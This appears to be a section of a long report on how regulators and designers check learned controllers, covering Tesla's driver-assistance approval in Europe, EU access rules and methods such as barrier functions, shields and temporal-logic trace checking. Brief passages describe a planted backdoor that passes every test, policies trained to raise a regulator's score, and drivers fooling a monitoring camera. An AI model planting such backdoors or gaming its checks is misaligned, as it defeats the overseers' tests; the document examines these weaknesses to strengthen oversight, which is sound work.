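Tesla's self-driving software let the driver choose a margin of up to 50% above the speed limit, so it could travel at 75 km/h on a street with a limit of 50. In June the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026).

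Tesla had included the setting on purpose and RDW had approved a system that contained it, so nobody needed the weights or a thousand test runs to discover it. The two authorities disagreed about what the safety rule should be, and no evidence about the car could have settled that. In ROVER, the regulator writes the rules before the first run, so such a disagreement would come up before testing began.

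Tesla then asked for a lower cap on the speed margin, and on 3 November RDW approved a maximum of 10% (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). The margin also returns to zero each time the car starts. *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Germany had made its support conditional on the 10% cap and a new name. It also reports that RDW thought the changes would not harm the way the car drives, so the existing approval did not need amending. On 16 November RDW approved further limits, including a requirement that drivers hold the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

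This resembles a round of ROVER, in which regulators object and the designer submits a new version. But the changes RDW describes are to the limits around the policy, and a software cap on speed is much easier to verify than a retrained network. The cap still falls short of Sweden's demand, since a car set to the maximum would drive at 55 km/h on that street.

The EU has yet to decide whether to approve Tesla's driver-assistance system. The committee of member states that handles motor vehicles did not vote at two earlier meetings, and the Commission has moved the next one from 1 to 15 December 2026, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population. About a dozen now allow the system, including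 Finland and, more recently, Italy. Finland recognised the Dutch approval on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System* (2026).

In a letter that Jakobi cites, the Commission wrote that everyone involved still considers technical changes necessary to resolve safety concerns. On 4 December, Matta reported in *Tesla FSD* that the Commission was still asking for these changes. If the member states reject the draft decision, the existing national approvals lapse after six months.

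### When there is no driver to take over

When a vehicle has no supervising driver, the authority can't count on anyone to catch the policy's errors. The EU's rules for approving such vehicles are in Regulation (EU) 2022/1426. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the regulation as first adopted covered fully automated vehicles produced in small series that operate in a fixed area or on a fixed route. That would include a shuttle between a station and an airport, but not a private car that drives itself anywhere.

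The authority first reviews documents in which the manufacturer must define the *operational design domain* (the conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself, such as certain roads, speeds and weather), identify the hazards, explain how the design deals with each one and supply supporting evidence. The authority then audits the manufacturer's safety management, and a firm could fail this audit even if its vehicle is good. Safety management includes how the company finds faults, controls software changes and responds to reports from the road.

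The vehicle's own runs become easy to interpret only after that. On a track, testers can repeat a planned situation, such as a car cutting in or a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. On public roads they lose that control but encounter situations that nobody planned. The manufacturer can add simulations, but it must show that its simulator is credible. After approval it must report safety-relevant events to the authority, which can investigate and withdraw the approval.

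Authorities rely so heavily on documents and audits partly because tests are short. The regulation gives one death per ten million hours of operation as an indication of what is acceptable. RDW's programme, which was for a different kind of system, would have to run more than 3,000 times as long to cover ten million hours once.

A similar combination is now the basis of an international standard. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted the first global technical regulation on automated driving, an effort led jointly by China, the EU, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada and Japan. According to China Daily's *Automated driving global code greenlit* (2026), it covers safety management, safety documentation, testing and validation, and safety after deployment, and how to audit and assess them. The regulation does not itself approve any vehicle. Participating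 countries put its requirements into their own law and can keep their own way of enforcing them. Autohaus' *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos* summarises the required level of safety as at least that of a human driver, and describes the demands on driving ability as modest.

Two cars that China approved in December 2025, also described by China Daily, show how narrow an operational design domain can be. One may drive itself in a single lane, in congestion, at up to 50 km/h on specific expressways in Chongqing. The other may reach 80 km/h on designated highways in Beijing. Even if an authority can't predict how a policy will behave everywhere, it can limit where the policy has to behave well. A narrow domain also makes a sample of test runs more representative, because people will use the car in few enough places for testers to visit them.

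### The road as a laboratory

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Magnus Eriksson (2026), a researcher at Lund University, treats these rules as a response to opacity. Eriksson starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three forms of algorithmic opacity, which closely match the three senses of "black box" in the previous section. Eriksson adds a fourth form, the opacity of behaviour that emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment. Publishing the weights would not remove this opacity.

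Eriksson argues that Regulation 2022/1426 changes vehicle approval in three ways. It limits where automated driving may take place. It tests how the whole system behaves in scenarios instead of testing the mechanisms of individual parts. It also relies so much on road tests and monitoring after sale that testing and deployment are no longer separate. Eriksson concludes that the uncertainty is never resolved before approval, and that the public become subjects of a growing real-world experiment as authorities and manufacturers keep adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards.

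The Tesla case falls under other rules, but it fits the description fairly well. RDW approved the system, asked for monthly data from tens of thousands of cars, and approved tighter limits seven months later. The Tesla's owner chose to switch the system on, but a cyclist in Utrecht is part of this process without having agreed to it.

Monitoring is a fair response to the uncertainty that every approval leaves, but it only partly answers the criticism of the rules. Medicines also go on sale before anyone knows their rarest side effects, but a drug trial has a protocol, an independent ethics committee and usually rules for stopping early. Monthly reports would provide similar protection only if the authority had decided in advance what result would lead it to suspend the approval, and if people outside could find out whether that result had occurred. RDW says that it may investigate further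 or impose measures, but its public explanation gives no threshold for doing so.

### Certification by the manufacturer

The United States has no equivalent of RDW's decision. Manufacturers there certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) checks afterwards. Those standards deal mainly with equipment and crash protection, and none sets a driving test for software. NHTSA can require crash reports, demand internal documents and order a recall. It may therefore see more of a company's records than a European authority does, but usually after people have used the product for some time.

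Popa describes an example of a problem found this way. NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted while the system drove. Owners fool the monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves. One owner who sleeps at the wheel told NBC: "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away." This is the driver from the earlier calculation, who relaxes so much as the policy improves that the car becomes more dangerous. In September, US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi asked the government whether the monitoring works.

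RDW warns that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable, so the videos do not show that the European monitor fails. They do suggest an obvious test, which is to have drivers try to cheat the monitor. RDW does not say in its public explanation whether its thousand runs included such drivers.

The contrast between Europe and America also applies only to cars. For most machinery sold in the EU, the manufacturer assesses its own product, draws up a technical file and attaches the CE mark, which shows that the product complies with EU law. So a warehouse robot may go on sale in Europe without any regulator having run it.

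### Robots that are not cars

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 will replace the EU's existing machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Under the regulation, manufacturers can normally assess their own products, but they must involve a *notified body* for safety functions that rely on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products.

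The exception is narrower than it may sound. Suppose a delivery robot uses a learned policy to find its way, while a separate, conventionally programmed scanner cuts the motors whenever a person comes too close. The scanner performs the safety function, so the learned policy alone would probably not send the manufacturer to a notified body. This encourages designers to put a simple safeguard around a complicated policy, which is good engineering but leaves the policy unexamined. The term "self-evolving" is also open to dispute. It clearly covers a robot that keeps learning after sale, but it is less clear whether it covers one whose weights the designer froze at the factory.

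Authorities can examine more than the finished machine. For an autonomous machine whose safety depends on sensor data, the technical file must describe the system's capabilities and limits and how it was developed, tested and validated. National authorities can also obtain the source code or programming logic of safety-related software if they give reasons and need it to check compliance with the safety requirements.

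The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has more detailed rules on access for "high-risk" systems. They do not apply directly to cars, which the act leaves to vehicle law. In the version adopted in 2024, high-risk systems include AI that serves as a safety component of machinery, if the machinery needs an outside assessment. That version set August 2027 as the starting date for AI in such products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest, and lawmakers went on to negotiate over leaving AI in machinery to machinery law alone.

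Annex VII of the act, in the 2024 text, governs what a notified body sees before it issues a certificate. The body examines the technical documentation and, where its task requires, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. If the manufacturer's tests don't satisfy the body, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can obtain the trained model, including the relevant parameters, only on a reasoned request, after all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". If the training data are at fault, the manufacturer must retrain the system before applying again.

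Article 74 covers market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that police products already on sale. They too get the documentation and the datasets. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and if tests and audits based on the manufacturer's material "have been exhausted or proved insufficient".

### Tests before code

The AI Act puts documents and training data first, then tests, then code. Casper and colleagues would call access to the documents and data outside-the-box access. Neither vehicle law nor machinery law sets such an order. A car authority decides for itself what software it needs to see, and a machinery authority has to show that it needs the code, but not that it tried everything else first.

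The order makes sense for accidental faults but works badly for faults that tests are unlikely to find. If a designer has planted a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, the controller passes every test, and the notified body has no grounds to argue that testing has proved insufficient. Article 74 is slightly easier to satisfy, because an authority that has exhausted its tests need not also show that they were inadequate.

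Article 74 has a different weakness. It grants access to "source code", while Annex VII refers to trained models and their parameters. The code that runs the TurtleBot's network could be a page long and identical for a safe policy and a dangerous one, because the difference lies in the weights. An authority would want to establish that its right to the code includes the weights.

The first premise is therefore false as a general statement about European law, but it often holds in practice. The table lists the main powers, using the 2024 text of the AI Act.

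| Authority | What it sees | What it may order |
|---|---|---|
| RDW, approving a car | Its own test runs, the manufacturer's data and documents, and any software it considers necessary | Refusal or withdrawal of approval, more frequent reports, corrective measures |
| Approval authority under Regulation 2022/1426 | Safety documentation, an audit of the manufacturer, track and road tests, reports from use | The same, with approval tied to an operational design domain |
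| NHTSA, United States | Crash reports and internal documents, mostly after sale | A recall |
| Notified body, AI Act | Documentation, datasets and tests, with the trained model as a last resort | Further tests, refusal or withdrawal of a certificate |
| Market surveillance authority, AI Act | Documentation and datasets, with source code once tests are exhausted or insufficient | Correction, withdrawal from sale or recall |
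| Market surveillance authority, Machinery Regulation | The technical file, with safety-related code on a reasoned request | Correction, withdrawal from sale or recall |

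## Checking a finished controller and building a safe one

The delivery robot's scanner in the previous section makes the robot safer but provides no evidence about its learned policy. A hundred recorded runs would provide that evidence without changing the robot. *Verification* means checking whether an existing policy meets a requirement, and *synthesis* means constructing a policy that meets it. Both start from a *specification*, a safety rule precise enough for a program to check.

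### The same statement with a different unknown

Let φ be the specification, $I$ the set of permitted starting states, and $\tau_\pi(x_0)$ the trace that policy π produces from $x_0$. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Verification and synthesis both concern this statement:

$$\text{for every } x_0 \in I:\quad \tau_\pi(x_0) \models \varphi$$

In verification, the examiner is given π and checks whether the statement is true. In synthesis, the designer has to find a π that makes it true. Manganaris and colleagues call programs built this way "correct-by-construction". For a probabilistic policy, the statement must either cover every trace the policy can produce from $x_0$ or set a minimum probability.

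ROVER's half-metre rule is useful for comparing methods. The TurtleBot must never stay within 0.5 m of an obstacle for more than 50 steps. Sakano and colleagues wrote this rule in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for specifying how measured quantities must behave over time. An equivalent version needs only a counter, $k$, which goes up by one at every step the robot spends within 0.5 m of an obstacle and resets to zero when the robot moves away. The robot breaks the rule when $k$ reaches 51.

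### Restricting actions with a barrier function

It is easiest to begin with a stricter rule, that the robot must never come within 0.5 m of an obstacle at all. A *barrier function* gives each state $x$ a number $h(x)$ that is zero or more inside a safe set and negative outside it. It is a *control barrier function* if, everywhere in the safe set, the robot has at least one action $u$ that keeps the number from falling too fast:

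$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } h(x) \ge 0, \text{ some } u \text{ gives } h(f(x,u)) \ge \gamma\, h(x)$$

Here $f$ is the response of the robot and its surroundings, as before, and γ is a constant between 0 and 1 (not the discount factor from training). Suppose $h$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle minus 0.5 m, and γ is 0.8. At 0.9 m, $h$ is 0.4 and must be at least 0.32 after the next step, so the robot may come at most 8 cm closer. At 0.6 m it may come only 2 cm closer. If every action satisfies the inequality, $h$ never becomes negative and the robot never leaves the safe set.

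A *safety filter* applies this test while the robot runs. If the policy proposes an action that would break the inequality, the filter substitutes the closest action that satisfies it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes such filters as independent of the policy, so a filter works without access to its weights. But it does need a model of $f$ to predict the next state.

The TurtleBot exposes a difficulty. Its forward speed is constant, so it can turn but not brake. If it covers 3 cm per step and faces a wall from 0.6 m away, no turning rate will limit its approach to 2 cm. Distance minus 0.5 m is therefore not a control barrier function for this robot. A valid function has to take the heading into account:

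$$h = d - 0.5 - r\,(1 - \sin\theta)$$

Here $d$ is the distance to a long flat wall, $r$ is the radius of the robot's tightest turn, and θ is 0° when the robot heads straight at the wall and 90° when it runs parallel to it. If $r$ is 0.3 m, a robot heading straight at the wall must begin to turn at 0.8 m. This formula works for one wall, but a table beside the robot could block the turn. According to *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the main challenge is finding a barrier function that respects the limits of the motors, and using it is easy after that.

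The actual rule lets the robot come close for a while. Manganaris and colleagues cite time-varying barrier functions, which can express such deadlines. For example, the filter could require a distance of at least $0.1 + 0.008k$ metres at step $k$ whenever the robot is near an obstacle. The robot could pass within 11 cm of a chair leg at first, but would have to be 30 cm away by the 25th step and 50 cm away by the 50th. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (2023) goes further, describing a method for training a neural controller that is guaranteed to satisfy a given STL specification.

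With a valid function and an accurate model, the safety guarantee covers every run that starts in the safe set, but it does not ensure that the robot completes its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create resting points that the original controller did not have. For example, a robot that can stop might stay 0.6 m from a table forever, with its target on the other side. Designers also often use a neural network to approximate a barrier function that they can't write down. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of methods for judging robot policies, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee holds for the approximation only if someone separately checks that it meets the conditions. They add that the experiments behind one prominent method of this kind omit the check.

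### Blocking actions with a shield

A *shield* also stands between the policy and the motors, but its designer computes it in advance from a finite model. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build one for a learning robot. The designer turns the rule into a small state machine with a failure state. For the TurtleBot, this machine is the counter $k$, and the failure state is 51. The designer also writes a coarse model of the surroundings that lists everything that might happen after each action. A program combines the two into a game between the robot and its surroundings, and finds the states from which the robot can avoid failure whatever the surroundings do. The shield blocks any action that might lead out of those states.

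Alshiekh and colleagues describe a 100-litre water tank. Up to 2 litres per second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could then fill it. At 94 litres nothing has gone wrong yet, but opening the valve could make an overflow unavoidable.

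The TurtleBot's shield would plan ahead in the same way. If the robot is in a corner that takes 12 steps to leave, the shield must start steering it out by $k = 39$. A rule with a deadline suits this method because any violation can be detected after a finite number of steps. A rule that the robot must eventually reach its target, with no time limit, would not work because no finite run could violate it.

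The method needs the coarse model and control over the robot's commands, but not the policy's weights. Alshiekh and colleagues note that a shield placed after the policy works even if the policy is fixed and has no information about the shield. They prove that the robot can break the rule only after its surroundings do something the model excludes, and that the shield blocks no more than it must, given what the model allows. The shield has to stay on after training, because the policy may never have learned to avoid the actions the shield blocked.

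Building a shield has become much easier, at least in simple worlds. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model of a grid-based game with a single command, computes the risk of every action in every state, and hides the risky ones from the policy during training. No one can generate an accurate model of a real room that easily.

Chance causes a more basic problem, because a shield of the original kind blocks any action with even a tiny probability of leading to failure, which on a real floor might be nearly all of them. A shield can instead allow a limited amount of risk, but *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can then be both safe and as permissive as possible. Suppose a robot is equally likely to enter a left or a right corridor. Each corridor has a shortcut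 that always ends in a collision, and the rule allows collisions in at most half of all runs. A policy that takes only one of the shortcuts obeys the rule, but a policy that takes both always crashes. A shield that has to decide in the left corridor has no information about what the policy would have done in the right one. If it allows both shortcuts, some policies will break the rule, and if it blocks either, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit. The paper also shows that a standard type of probabilistic shield, which judges each action separately, doesn't guarantee the stated limit.

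### Rewarding obedience

A designer can instead put the rule into the reward and train a policy to follow it. The designer must control the training and have somewhere for the robot to practise, usually a simulator, but doesn't need equations for the robot's motion.

An ordinary reward depends on the current state, and a set of laser readings doesn't show how long the robot has been near an obstacle. Manganaris and colleagues describe adding recent states to the current one, though for this rule adding $k$ would be enough. The reward could then be the run's robustness value, but a single score at the end gives little guidance about which step was at fault. TGPO, a method Wan and colleagues describe, therefore splits an STL formula into subgoals and standing constraints and rewards progress on them during the run.

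However the designer arranges it, a reward discourages breaking the rule but does not prevent it. Suppose reaching the target earns 100 points and every step beyond the 50th near an obstacle loses one point. If the only alternative to lingering for 20 extra steps is a detour that risks missing the target, a policy that lingers may well score higher. A larger penalty makes this less likely, but training still may not find the best policy under the new reward. A reward derived from the rule itself can also favor the wrong policy. Manganaris and colleagues recount that researchers derived rewards from one type of automaton, a machine that tracks progress through a rule, before others proved that for some tasks no reward of that type makes the highest-scoring policy the one most likely to obey. Researchers have since found automata without this defect.

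ROVER's designers used a looser version of this approach. They increased the TurtleBot's penalty for being close to obstacles and trained it for a few hundred more episodes. The larger penalty discourages lingering, but it also discourages harmless brief approaches. The share of runs that followed the 50-step rule rose from 45% to 67%. A working shield with an accurate model would have prevented the violations in the remaining third.

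### Proving something about every run

To check a finished policy with the same breadth, an examiner needs white-box access to the policy and a model of its surroundings. Three families of methods can then be used, and Manganaris and colleagues find that those that can handle the most complicated rules work worst on large systems.

*Model checking* handles the widest range of rules. A program explores every possible run of a finite model and returns either a proof or a run that breaks the rule. Dividing ROVER's 5 m by 5 m simulated room into 10 cm squares, with 16 headings and 51 permitted values of $k$, gives about two million states, which a computer can manage. Adding one walking person, who could be in any of the 2,500 squares, raises the number to about five billion. The robot's laser readings also vary within a square, so the checker has to allow for every turn the policy might choose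 there.

*Reachability analysis* starts from the set of possible initial states and, without using squares, computes a set that is sure to contain every state the robot could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets includes a state with $k = 51$, the robot always keeps the rule. The sets have to be slightly too large to ensure that they miss no reachable state, and the excess builds up. An uncertainty of 5 cm that grows by 3% per step reaches 22 cm after 50 steps. If the robot clears the half-metre line by 15 cm, the analysis will flag a violation that can never happen. Manganaris and colleagues report that methods of this kind have mostly succeeded on small simulated systems, such as drones and simplified cars.

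*Certificates* apply to fewer rules but cope better with size. The examiner looks for a barrier function for the policy as it stands:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } h(x) \ge 0:\quad h(f(x,\pi(x))) \ge \gamma\, h(x)$$

This is almost the designer's inequality, except that it requires the policy's own action, $\pi(x)$, to be safe in each state, whereas the designer only needed a safe action to exist. To prove this for every state, the examiner needs to know both $f$ and $\pi$.

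### Searching for a failure and scoring what happened

*Falsification* searches for one run that breaks the rule instead of trying to prove that no such run exists. The searcher runs the robot from some starting position, computes the robustness value, and changes the position of the robot or the obstacles in whatever way seems likely to lower that value. If a chair near the doorway makes the robot linger for 30 steps, a chair slightly closer may make it linger for 45, and a few more trials may produce 51. The searcher must control the test conditions but does not need the weights, although some versions use the weights to find parts of the network that earlier tests have not exercised.

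One run that breaks the rule disproves the claim that the controller always follows it, but failing to find such a run does not prove the claim. The number of failures found is also a poor estimate of how often the robot will fail in use, because the search targets bad conditions. If 40 of 100 searched runs fail, the failure rate in an ordinary room might still be one in ten thousand.

*Trace checking*, which ROVER uses, scores whatever runs it receives. For the 50-step rule, a program goes through the recorded distances once and updates $k$. A hundred runs of 800 steps take 80,000 comparisons, which a laptop can do in a fraction of a second. Scoring time depends on the length of the traces and the complexity of the rule, but not on the size of the network, because the network has already run by the time the check begins. Equally long traces from a policy with 275 parameters and one with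 552 billion take the same time to score.

Producing the traces can take much more time and effort. Wan and colleagues stress that real robots take time to run and that someone has to measure the state. A simulator gives the exact distance to each obstacle, but in a real room the examiner needs cameras or other sensors. An error of 3 cm near the half-metre line could determine whether $k$ returns to zero.

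The larger limitation is that the result applies only to the recorded runs. A trace check covers the hundred starting states that someone happened to use, whereas verification in the strict sense covers every $x_0$ in $I$. Manganaris and colleagues reserve "formal verification" for proofs that cover all executions, and present evaluating recorded behaviour as a lighter alternative when a system is too complex to prove anything about. Sakano and colleagues use "verification" in a weaker sense for ROVER, whose scores rest on exact logic but prove nothing about the policy as a whole.

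| Method | Question asked | Inputs needed | Output | Guarantee | Typical failure | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function as a filter | Which actions keep the robot in the safe set? | Model of motion, control of commands | A corrected action | Every run stays safe if the model is right | Nobody finds a valid function, or the robot gets stuck | Designer |
| Shield | Which actions might make a violation unavoidable? | Finite model of surroundings, control of commands | A list of permitted actions, or a replacement | No violation if the model is right | The model is wrong, or the shield blocks too much | Designer |
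| Temporal-logic reward | Which policy scores best on the rule and the task? | Control of training, a simulator | A new policy | Usually none | The policy accepts the penalty | Designer |
| White-box verification | Does every run keep the rule? | Weights, model of surroundings | A proof, a counterexample or no answer | Covers every run in the model | The system is too large, or the result is a false alarm | Designer, or a regulator with access |
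| Falsification | Does any run break the rule? | Control of test conditions | A failing run, or nothing | Only that a failure found is real | The search misses a failure | Designer or regulator |
| Trace checking | Did these runs keep the rule? | Recorded traces | A score for each run | Exact for these runs only | The runs are unrepresentative or badly measured | Designer or regulator |

The last column depends on more than the weights. A regulator with a model of the robot's motion could build a filter or a shield without the weights, but would have to insert it between the policy and the motors to use it. That would change the product, and the regulator would then be certifying a product that was partly its own work.

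### A test used as a design tool

A project's purpose may be hard to tell from its mathematics, as the same group's earlier work shows. *A Framework for Black-Box Controller Design to Automatically Satisfy Specifications* (Sakano, 2025), presented at a conference on unmanned aircraft, describes a project on the *Mario Kart* driver. It uses STL and TeLEx, the program that also computes ROVER's scores, but its stated aim is to design a controller.

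In this project, TeLEx was given the rule that the kart's speed must stay below some unspecified limit whenever it is turning. It then found the tightest limit that a recorded trace satisfied, 44.16 metres per second. In the same way, it found that the kart reached 20 metres per second after 32 seconds and that one turn lasted 23 seconds. If the designer decides that 44 metres per second is too fast for a bend, the reward needs changing. At the time of the presentation, Sakano had completed one round of this process but had not yet begun the redesign.

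TeLEx also tested the completed speed rule against the trace, which passed by a margin of 0.004. The trace was almost certain to pass because the limit came from it. This is harmless in a design project, but a regulator who set limits this way would approve whatever the designer submitted. ROVER avoids the problem by setting the numbers before the runs begin.

### Certificates without a model

Certificates normally come from white-box methods, but two research groups have tried to obtain them from observation alone. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) starts with two neural networks, a policy and a barrier function for it. A monitor observes the running system and flags every state in which the robot is unsafe or the barrier function violates one of its conditions. Training continues on the flagged states, and the cycle can repeat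 until the monitor flags no more.

Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger tried this on a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone initially spent 93.99% of its time outside the unsafe region. Retraining only on states where it was unsafe raised this to 96.61%, and using the barrier function as well raised it to 99.13%, even though the monitor flagged fewer states (548 instead of 878). In a two-minute flight, the unsafe time fell from about seven seconds to one. The barrier function's warnings are useful because they can come before the drone enters the unsafe region. But even after the repair, the function violated its inequality about 9% of the time, so it didn't prove that the drone was safe. The researchers also say that their method doesn't guarantee a correct policy.

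The black box in their work is the drone's dynamics. The policy is open and the method changes its weights, so this is a designer's tool. But the algorithm also has a second setting, which they tested on a simulated ship, that leaves the policy alone and retrains only the barrier function. An outside examiner could use this setting because the monitor checks the inequality without reading the policy's weights. It only compares the function's value at one observed state with its value at the next.

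Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, stay entirely on the checking side. They assume that neither the dynamics nor the random disturbances are known, and fit a barrier function to pairs of states, each consisting of a state and the one that followed it. If the fit succeeds, then with confidence $1-\delta$, at least a share $1-\alpha_1$ of the states in the safe set have a probability of at least $1-\alpha_2$ of staying in the set at the next step. The simplest version for functions with $m$ adjustable coefficients needs this many pairs:

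$$N \ge \frac{2}{\alpha_1 \alpha_2}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + m + 1\right)$$

With ten coefficients and δ, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ all at 1%, this comes to about 312,000 pairs. An examiner would also have to start the robot from randomly chosen states, because successive states in an ordinary run are not independent samples.

Unlike trace checking, the result covers states that nobody observed, but the guarantee applies only one step ahead. A robot with a 99% chance of staying safe at each step could have as little as a 61% chance of staying safe for 50 steps, even if it never entered a state that the guarantee excludes. Wu and colleagues consider longer guarantees generally infeasible for a complete black box, where the examiner has no prior knowledge such as a limit on how much a slight change in the starting state can change the outcome.

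### One formula in two roles

The regulator could write the 50-step rule in STL and use it to score a hundred runs, and the designer could then use the same formula as a reward. Wan and colleagues note that the calculation is the same for recorded and simulated runs. When the regulator scores a policy whose weights are frozen, the score is evidence about that policy. But if the designer's training software adjusts the weights to raise the score, a high score becomes weaker evidence, for reasons a later section examines. Sakano and colleagues still want designers to have the regulator's specifications, and a designer can hardly build a robot to meet a secret rule.

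Checking a controller and building one differ partly in their mathematics. A control barrier function requires that a safe action exist, while a certificate for a finished policy requires that the policy choose one. But checking and building share the same logic, scores and sometimes the whole algorithm, so they differ mainly in whether the user can change the controller and whether they want a better controller or an assessment of the one they have.

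## From a safety rule to a score

Sakano and colleagues applied ROVER's scoring to six rules, three for the *Mario Kart* driver and three for the TurtleBot, and found that retraining raised the pass rate on all six. Most of the gains are large, but their cause is less clear, and some of ROVER's summary metrics are less informative than they seem.

### Always, eventually and until

The simplest rule in Signal Temporal Logic (STL) is an inequality about a measured quantity, such as speed < 900, which is true or false at any one moment. Three operators extend such rules over time. "Always" (G, for "globally") requires a condition to hold at every moment of an interval, while "eventually" (F, for "finally") requires it to hold at at least one moment in the interval. "A until B" (U) requires B to become true at some point and A to hold at every moment before then.

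The kart's speed limit of 900 metres per minute needs only "always", and the TurtleBot's time limit, which gives it 800 steps to reach its target, needs only "eventually". "Until" suits the rule that the kart may not accelerate in a sharp turn before the turn has nearly levelled out. Many rules combine operators. For example, a kart that leaves the track must return within 60 steps:

$$G\big(\text{off track} \rightarrow F_{[0,60]}\ \text{on track}\big)$$

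The arrow means "if … then", and the subscript gives the interval in steps. The formula requires that whenever the kart is off the track, it returns to the track within the next 60 steps.

This is a fair translation of the English rule, but it has a loophole. A kart could drive on the dirt for 60 steps, touch the track for one, and go back to the dirt. It would spend 98% of the lap off the track and never break the rule. The TurtleBot's rule about sharp turns avoids this problem by putting an "always" inside the "eventually":

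$$G\big(|\dot\phi| > 0.2 \rightarrow F_{[0,50]}\, G_{[0,5]}\ |\dot\phi| \le 0.2\big)$$

Here $\dot\phi$ is the robot's turning rate. A robot that turns sharply must return to gentle turning within 50 steps and then keep it up for at least five more, so a single gentle step is not enough. (The purpose of this rule is to reduce wear on the wheels, so it isn't a safety rule in the usual sense.)

Sakano and colleagues translated their rules into formulas by hand and note that language models are getting better at this. Whether a person or a model does the translation, a regulator would be wise to test each formula on a few invented runs, including some that satisfy the formula but should fail.

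### Scoring one run

A run's robustness value, written ρ, is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if the run broke it. The calculation starts with the inequalities and works outwards through the operators. Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, a description of a monitoring tool for robots, set out the standard definitions, which come to this:

| Part of the rule | Its robustness |
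|---|---|
| speed < 900 | 900 minus the speed |
| not A | The score of A with its sign reversed |
| A or B | The larger of the two scores |
| A and B | The smaller of the two scores |
| if A then B | The larger of B's score and A's score with its sign reversed |
| always A | The lowest score of A in the interval |
| eventually A | The highest score of A in the interval |
| A until B | At each moment, the smaller of B's score and A's lowest score before then; of these results, the largest |

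There are other ways to define robustness, but these minimum and maximum rules are the most common in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

Suppose a recording of the kart has five steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 880 | 895 | 905 | 890 | 870 |
| 900 minus speed | 20 | 5 | −5 | 10 | 30 |

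For "always below 900", the score is the lowest number in the bottom row, −5. The kart exceeded the limit by up to 5 metres per minute. For "eventually below 900", the score is the highest number, 30.

A more lenient rule requires a kart that reaches 900 to drop below 890 within two steps. At step 3 the kart is speeding, so the "if" part gives −5. But it slows to 870 by step 5, which is 20 below 890, so the "then" part gives 20. The step's score is the larger of the two, 20. At step 2 the kart is 5 below 900, so the "if" part gives 5. Its lowest speed in steps 2 to 4 is 890, so the "then" part gives 0 and the step scores 5. The other three steps score 20, 20 and 30. "Always" takes the lowest of the five scores, so the run passes with a score of 5.

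The score comes from step 2, even though the kart was within the limit then. If the kart had been going 5 faster, the two-step deadline would have started at that step, and the kart would have missed it.

Papers differ on how to interpret a score of zero. Sakano and colleagues count it as exactly satisfying the rule, while *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring* treats it as inconclusive. *Retrieval-Augmented Mining of Temporal Logic Specifications from Data* (2024) explains that zero might be inconclusive because an arbitrarily small change in the recording can change the verdict. If a rule requires a kart to stay below 900, a kart travelling at exactly 900 breaks the rule even though it scores zero.

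This affected an early ROVER result. The 2025 version of the kart experiment had a different third rule, which required the kart to finish a lap within 1,100 steps. Before retraining, 86 of 100 runs passed, the scores added up to 86, and the lowest score was 0. Presumably every pass scored 1 and every failure scored 0. If so, the 14 failures should have counted as passes, because the researchers defined a score of zero as a pass.

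### What the margin leaves out

Because "always" takes the lowest score, the worst moment alone determines the result. A kart that exceeds the limit by 12 for one step gets the same −12 as one that does so for a whole lap. Wan and colleagues describe a checker called SafeManip that reports when each violation happened and how long it lasted, but not its size. A regulator might well want to know the timing, duration and size of each violation.

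The ordinary margin also measures quantities, not timing. *Learning-Based Approaches to Predictive Monitoring with Conformal Statistical Guarantees* (2023) calls this *space robustness* and distinguishes it from *time robustness*, which measures how far events could shift in time before the verdict changed. Under the lap rule, a kart that finished in 1,101 steps and one that never finished would both have scored 0. Time robustness would have separated them, because the first missed the deadline by one step.

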